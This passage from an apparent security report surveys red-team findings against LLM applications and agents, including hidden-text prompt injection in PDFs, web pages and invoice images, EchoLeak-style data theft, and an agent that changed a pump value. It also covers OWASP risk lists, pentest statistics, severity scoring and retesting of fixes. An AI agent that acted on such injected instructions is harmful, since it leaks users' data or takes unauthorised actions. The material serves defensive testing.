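| Case | Depth | Entry point | Vulnerability | Impact | Would a conventional test have found it? |
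|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostar's chatbot | 1 | Edited conversation history | Server checked only the newest message; page ran the model's HTML | Guardrail bypass; script in the tester's own window | Yes, except the system prompt leak |
| usd HeroLab, uploaded PDF | 2 | White text | Uploaded text entered the system prompt | Tester's link in the answer | No |
| Purdue, data sheets | 2 | Hidden text | Model obeyed false corrections | Wrong facts in industrial documents | No |
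| usd HeroLab, numbered chatbots | 3 | Request to the server | No check of the user's rights | Control of a colleague's chatbot | Yes |
| usd HeroLab, document database | 3 | Document identifier | SQL injection | Access to every uploaded file | Yes |
| EchoLeak | 3 | Email | Injection; gap in the link filter; relay on an allowed domain | Theft of private data | Only the filter and relay |
| SearchLeak | 3 | Prompt in a link | Prompt ran at once; late cleaning of HTML; relay through Bing | Theft of email titles | The web bugs |
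| Kroll, refund agent | 4 | Words on an invoice image | Agent could approve refunds alone | Improper refund | Probably not |
| IBM, GitHub assistant | 4 | Stranger's bug report | Injection; weak isolation | Access to stored repositories | Only the isolation |
| IBM, agent platform | 4 | Debug interface | Code ran without the model; data stayed in containers | Arbitrary code; possible leaks between users | Yes |
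| Plant agent with mock SCADA | 5 | Hidden text in a web page | Injection; no permission check on writes | Changed pump value | Only the missing check |

A conventional test would have found at least one flaw in eight of the eleven cases. It would probably have missed the injected instructions in all six cases where they arrived inside a document, email, image, bug report or web page.

*AI Security*, a page where the testing firm SRLabs describes its work, also reports ordinary flaws. In the AI products the firm has tested, the easiest way in has been something like a debug interface left on or a service account with too many privileges. SRLabs therefore tests configuration and identity before the model.

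### Six groups and two OWASP lists

Most of these flaws fall into six groups, which are covered by two OWASP lists. The current Top 10 for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026), published on 3 August, treats the model as a component of an application. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced the previous December, treats the model as something that acts.

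| Group | Examples | LLM list, 2026 | Agent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through content | White-text PDF, EchoLeak, plant agent | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Excessive permissions | Refund agent, plant agent | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Broken access control | Numbered chatbots | No entry of its own | ASI03, if an agent misuses the access |
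| Unsafe handling of output | Eurostar, SearchLeak | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, if the output runs |
| Weak isolation | Both IBM products | No entry of its own | ASI05, in part |
| Exposed data | EchoLeak, Eurostar's system prompt | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No entry of its own; EchoLeak is an example under ASI01 |

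Broken access control and weak isolation don't fit the LLM list well because they are ordinary software flaws. A tester who used only that list could miss the flaw in the numbered chatbots, so the list should supplement a web test.

The lists also contain risks that testers did not check for in any of the eleven cases. One is Unbounded Consumption (LLM06), in which an attacker with little effort makes the model do a large amount of computation. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, describes in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) a fraud detection product that slowed down or stopped for legitimate users when testers sent it many demanding queries.

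For the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10, OWASP checked its contributors' opinions against real incidents for the first time. A practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but a ranking based on incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. The edition attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard on prompt injection and so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but such databases mostly record flaws in named software products. An injection against a company's private assistant may never get an entry, so the low count is weak evidence that the defences work.

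Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and is now seventh. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, with support from both the vote and the incident record.

Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to last in the ranking, although its entry now also covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used this flaw to get data out. Output handling is also quick to check, so the ranking is a poor guide to what to test first.

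### Cobalt's pooled results

Cobalt's pooled results give some idea of how common flaws are, which the cases above can't because somebody chose to publish each one. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the announcement of Cobalt's 2026 report, draws on thousands of tests for more than 2,700 organisations. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI products as high risk, compared with 12% across all of Cobalt's tests. Customers had fixed 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of product.

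Cobalt's 2025 report also rated 32% of AI findings as serious, but customers had fixed only 21% of those. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) puts the fix rate for serious findings of all kinds at 69%. Cobalt's report used more than 16,000 tests from 2017 to early 2025, including an unstated number of AI tests, which Cobalt began offering in 2022.

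The breakdown by type comes from the 2025 report and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. A dash means Cobalt's breakdown doesn't include the type.

| Type of finding | Share of AI findings in 2024 | Share in the 2026 data | Rated high risk in the 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | – | – |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
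| Stored XSS (a script saved on the site that runs for later visitors) | 9.7% | – | – |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | – | – |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | – | 0.5% | 50% |

These percentages probably come from small numbers of findings. The 2024 percentages are consistent with a total of 165 findings, of which SQL injection's 19.4% would be 32. A few badly written applications could account for that many. The 2026 figures are consistent with a total of 402, and the 50% in the last row would then be one finding out of two. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but the figures for the rarer types would still be a poor basis for planning.

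SQL injection may still occur in AI products even though the 2026 breakdown doesn't list it. The listed types add up to less than 60% of findings, and the rest may well include it. Cobalt warns that an application with a language model can have SQL injection as well as prompt injection.

Cobalt reports that the time customers took to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. The company thinks customers fixed the easy flaws first and have now reached harder ones. This is plausible, but the 2025 report calls its figure a mean and the 2026 article calls both figures medians, so part of the increase could come from a different calculation.

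### How far the figures reach

Cobalt sells these tests, and alarming results help it sell more. Its customers are also not a random sample. They can afford a penetration test and chose to buy one, perhaps because they take security seriously or were already worried about a product.

The comparison of 32% with 12% is also limited because it uses the high-risk share of findings, not the number of high-risk findings per product. A web test may produce a long list of minor faults, such as missing security settings. If testers report fewer minor faults in AI products, the high-risk share will be higher for those products even if they have the same number of serious flaws as others.

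CyberCX (2026), an Australian security firm that is part of Accenture, avoids this problem by counting tests. Half of its 2025 penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe flaw. Shadow AI Watch reports that the rate for web applications was 26%. CyberCX's data come from more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers over three years, though only some were AI tests. CyberCX also sells tests, but both companies found AI products worse than other software, despite working on different continents and counting differently.

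CyberCX's testers also found a mix of old and new flaws that the six groups don't separate well. Some applications relied on the model to determine who the user was and what they could see, and testers could change both results with the right prompts. This is broken access control, but a web tester who only edited requests might have missed it.

The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2025) recorded a 210% rise in reports of AI vulnerabilities and a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection. But organisations' adoption of AI programmes rose by 270%, so reports per programme may have fallen. HackerOne (2026) found that valid AI reports had grown by 222% in two years, with system prompt leaks up 557%. These figures show what researchers now look for and what companies accept as valid, but they don't measure the share of AI products that have a flaw.

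A faster average repair time can mislead because it covers only fixed flaws. In HackerOne's figures, the average across all severities fell from 135 days to 62, but the backlog still grew.

### How severity is scored

All the comparisons of serious findings depend on severity ratings. Most companies rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor chooses from fixed answers to questions such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something and how much data the attacker can read. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

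EchoLeak has two official scores. According to its entry in the public database GCVE (2025), Microsoft gave it 9.3, which is critical, and NIST, which runs the US national database, gave it 7.5, which is high. They agreed on how easy the attack was and that it could expose a great deal of private data. They disagreed on two answers:

| | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the flaw affect systems beyond the vulnerable one? | Yes | No |
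| Integrity: can the attacker alter information? | To a low degree | No |
| Exploitability, from the formula | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact, from the formula | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Score | 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3 | 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5 |

The factor of 1.08 applies when the scope changes. With Microsoft's answer on scope and NIST's on integrity, the score would be 8.6.

Both positions are defensible. Copilot exposed mail and files that other services store, which supports Microsoft's position on scope, but an assessor could regard Microsoft 365 as a single system. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer, while NIST may have considered only stored data.

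Microsoft and NIST also agreed that the attack needed no action by a victim, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question. If they had counted that question as a required action, the scores would have been 8.2 and 6.5. Careful assessors could therefore rate the same attack anywhere from medium to critical. Pen Test Partners and mldangelo disagreed about this kind of judgement in the Eurostar case.

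A score also leaves out much that a developer needs. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw from October 2025 with the same answers that Microsoft gave for EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3. The scores don't show how either attack worked or which defence failed. Both use version 3.1 of CVSS, which has no place for an attack success rate. A test report should therefore give the answers behind each score, the reason for any doubtful answer and the number of successful attempts.

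### What OWASP's AI score adds

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that raises a CVSS score when the flaw is in a powerful agent. The assessor rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and memory between sessions. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, for a total *F* of up to 10. If *B* is the CVSS score, then

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*.

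*T* reflects how far attackers have got, from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one they already exploit. *M* is 1 if the product has weak or no defences, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The CVSS score is only 6.9. With *F* = 7.5 and *T* = 0.97, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3, which raises the score to 9.2.

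OWASP concludes from such cases that when the uplift is large compared with the CVSS score, developers should restrict the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring approval, because patching the original flaw would leave most of the risk in place.

The formula is less convincing as a way to rank findings. Eight of OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and finish between 8.9 and 10. Seven of the eight end up rated critical, so a company would struggle to decide which to fix first. Strong defences can reduce a score by at most a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional.

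AIVSS also can't use EchoLeak's published scores, because they follow CVSS 3.1 and the formula requires version 4.0. Even if someone rescored EchoLeak under 4.0, the AIVSS uplift might be small. Copilot could read files but not send email by itself, so a strict assessor would give it 0 for both tools and autonomy, even though the attack stole private data. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to Spektion, a security vendor. For now, a tester could use the ten factors as a checklist and leave out the total.

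### Why repair is slow

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws in the models, which a customer's security staff often cannot fix. A company that rents a model can report a successful prompt injection to the supplier, but it cannot retrain the model or decide when a new version arrives.

This explains only part of the delay. Ordinary code can block the path EchoLeak used to send data out, or decide refunds like those in Kroll's test, without any change to the model. But these fixes take longer than updating a library because they may alter what the product does, and someone has to agree to lose a feature.

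Developers also lack the established fixes for language model flaws that they have for SQL injection, according to Adrian Furtuna, founder of Pentest-Tools.com, in an article copied on longform.social. Cobalt says companies often bring in security staff late, when there is pressure to launch, and then leave some flaws unfixed because the likely damage seems tolerable.

The low rate may also partly reflect timing. AI tests are recent, so companies have had less time to fix the findings than they have had for older types of product. Some of the 62% that remained open may be new.

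Developers under pressure often choose the quickest repair, which is to change the system prompt. Cobalt's testers got an AI tutor to discuss subjects unsuitable for its students' age. Their recommendations included a better system prompt and stricter checks on inputs and outputs. A new sentence in the prompt may block the testers' wording but not a rephrased attack. If a company closes the finding as soon as the original attack fails, its repair rate goes up while the product stays almost as easy to attack.

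### Four responses and how to retest them

In another of Cobalt's cases, testers used prompt injection on a fraud detection product whose model had access to transactions and customers' details. They obtained some personal information and the names of database tables.

The most reliable fix is to **remove the capability**. If the model can detect fraud without customers' names, the developers can leave the names out of its input. To retest, the testers check the logs for names anywhere in the model's input and use its credentials to request a name directly from the database. They also check every other tool that might return one. No wording can extract a name that the model never receives, so a few checks give a clear result. The testers should repeat them after major updates, in case a developer restores the field.

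Sometimes the product needs the data, and the developers can only **limit permissions**. For example, an analyst investigating one customer might get a model that can read only that customer's records. To check the limit, the testers open a case for an invented customer and request a second customer's records, first directly and then through the model. The software should refuse both requests but still return the first customer's records, which the product needs to work. Limiting permissions doesn't protect the records the model can still read, so the testers should also try to send those to an outsider.

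A **filter** is easier to add. It might block questions that resemble attacks, or answers that contain account numbers. In the retest, testers repeat the old attack and try new wordings, other languages and encoded answers. They also send ordinary questions to see how many the filter blocks by mistake, and test with the filter off to see what an attacker could reach if it failed. The report should give the attack success rates before and after the fix, say 40 in 200 attempts and then 3 in 200, instead of the word "fixed".

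The company can also **accept the risk**, which is reasonable when the possible harm is small or a repair would cost more than it saves. The decision should have a named owner, a reason and a review date. For an accepted risk, the retest checks whether the reason still holds. Eurostar, for example, could have accepted the risk of a script that ran only in the attacker's own chat window. If Eurostar later let support staff open customers' chats, as Lenovo did, it would have to reopen the finding.
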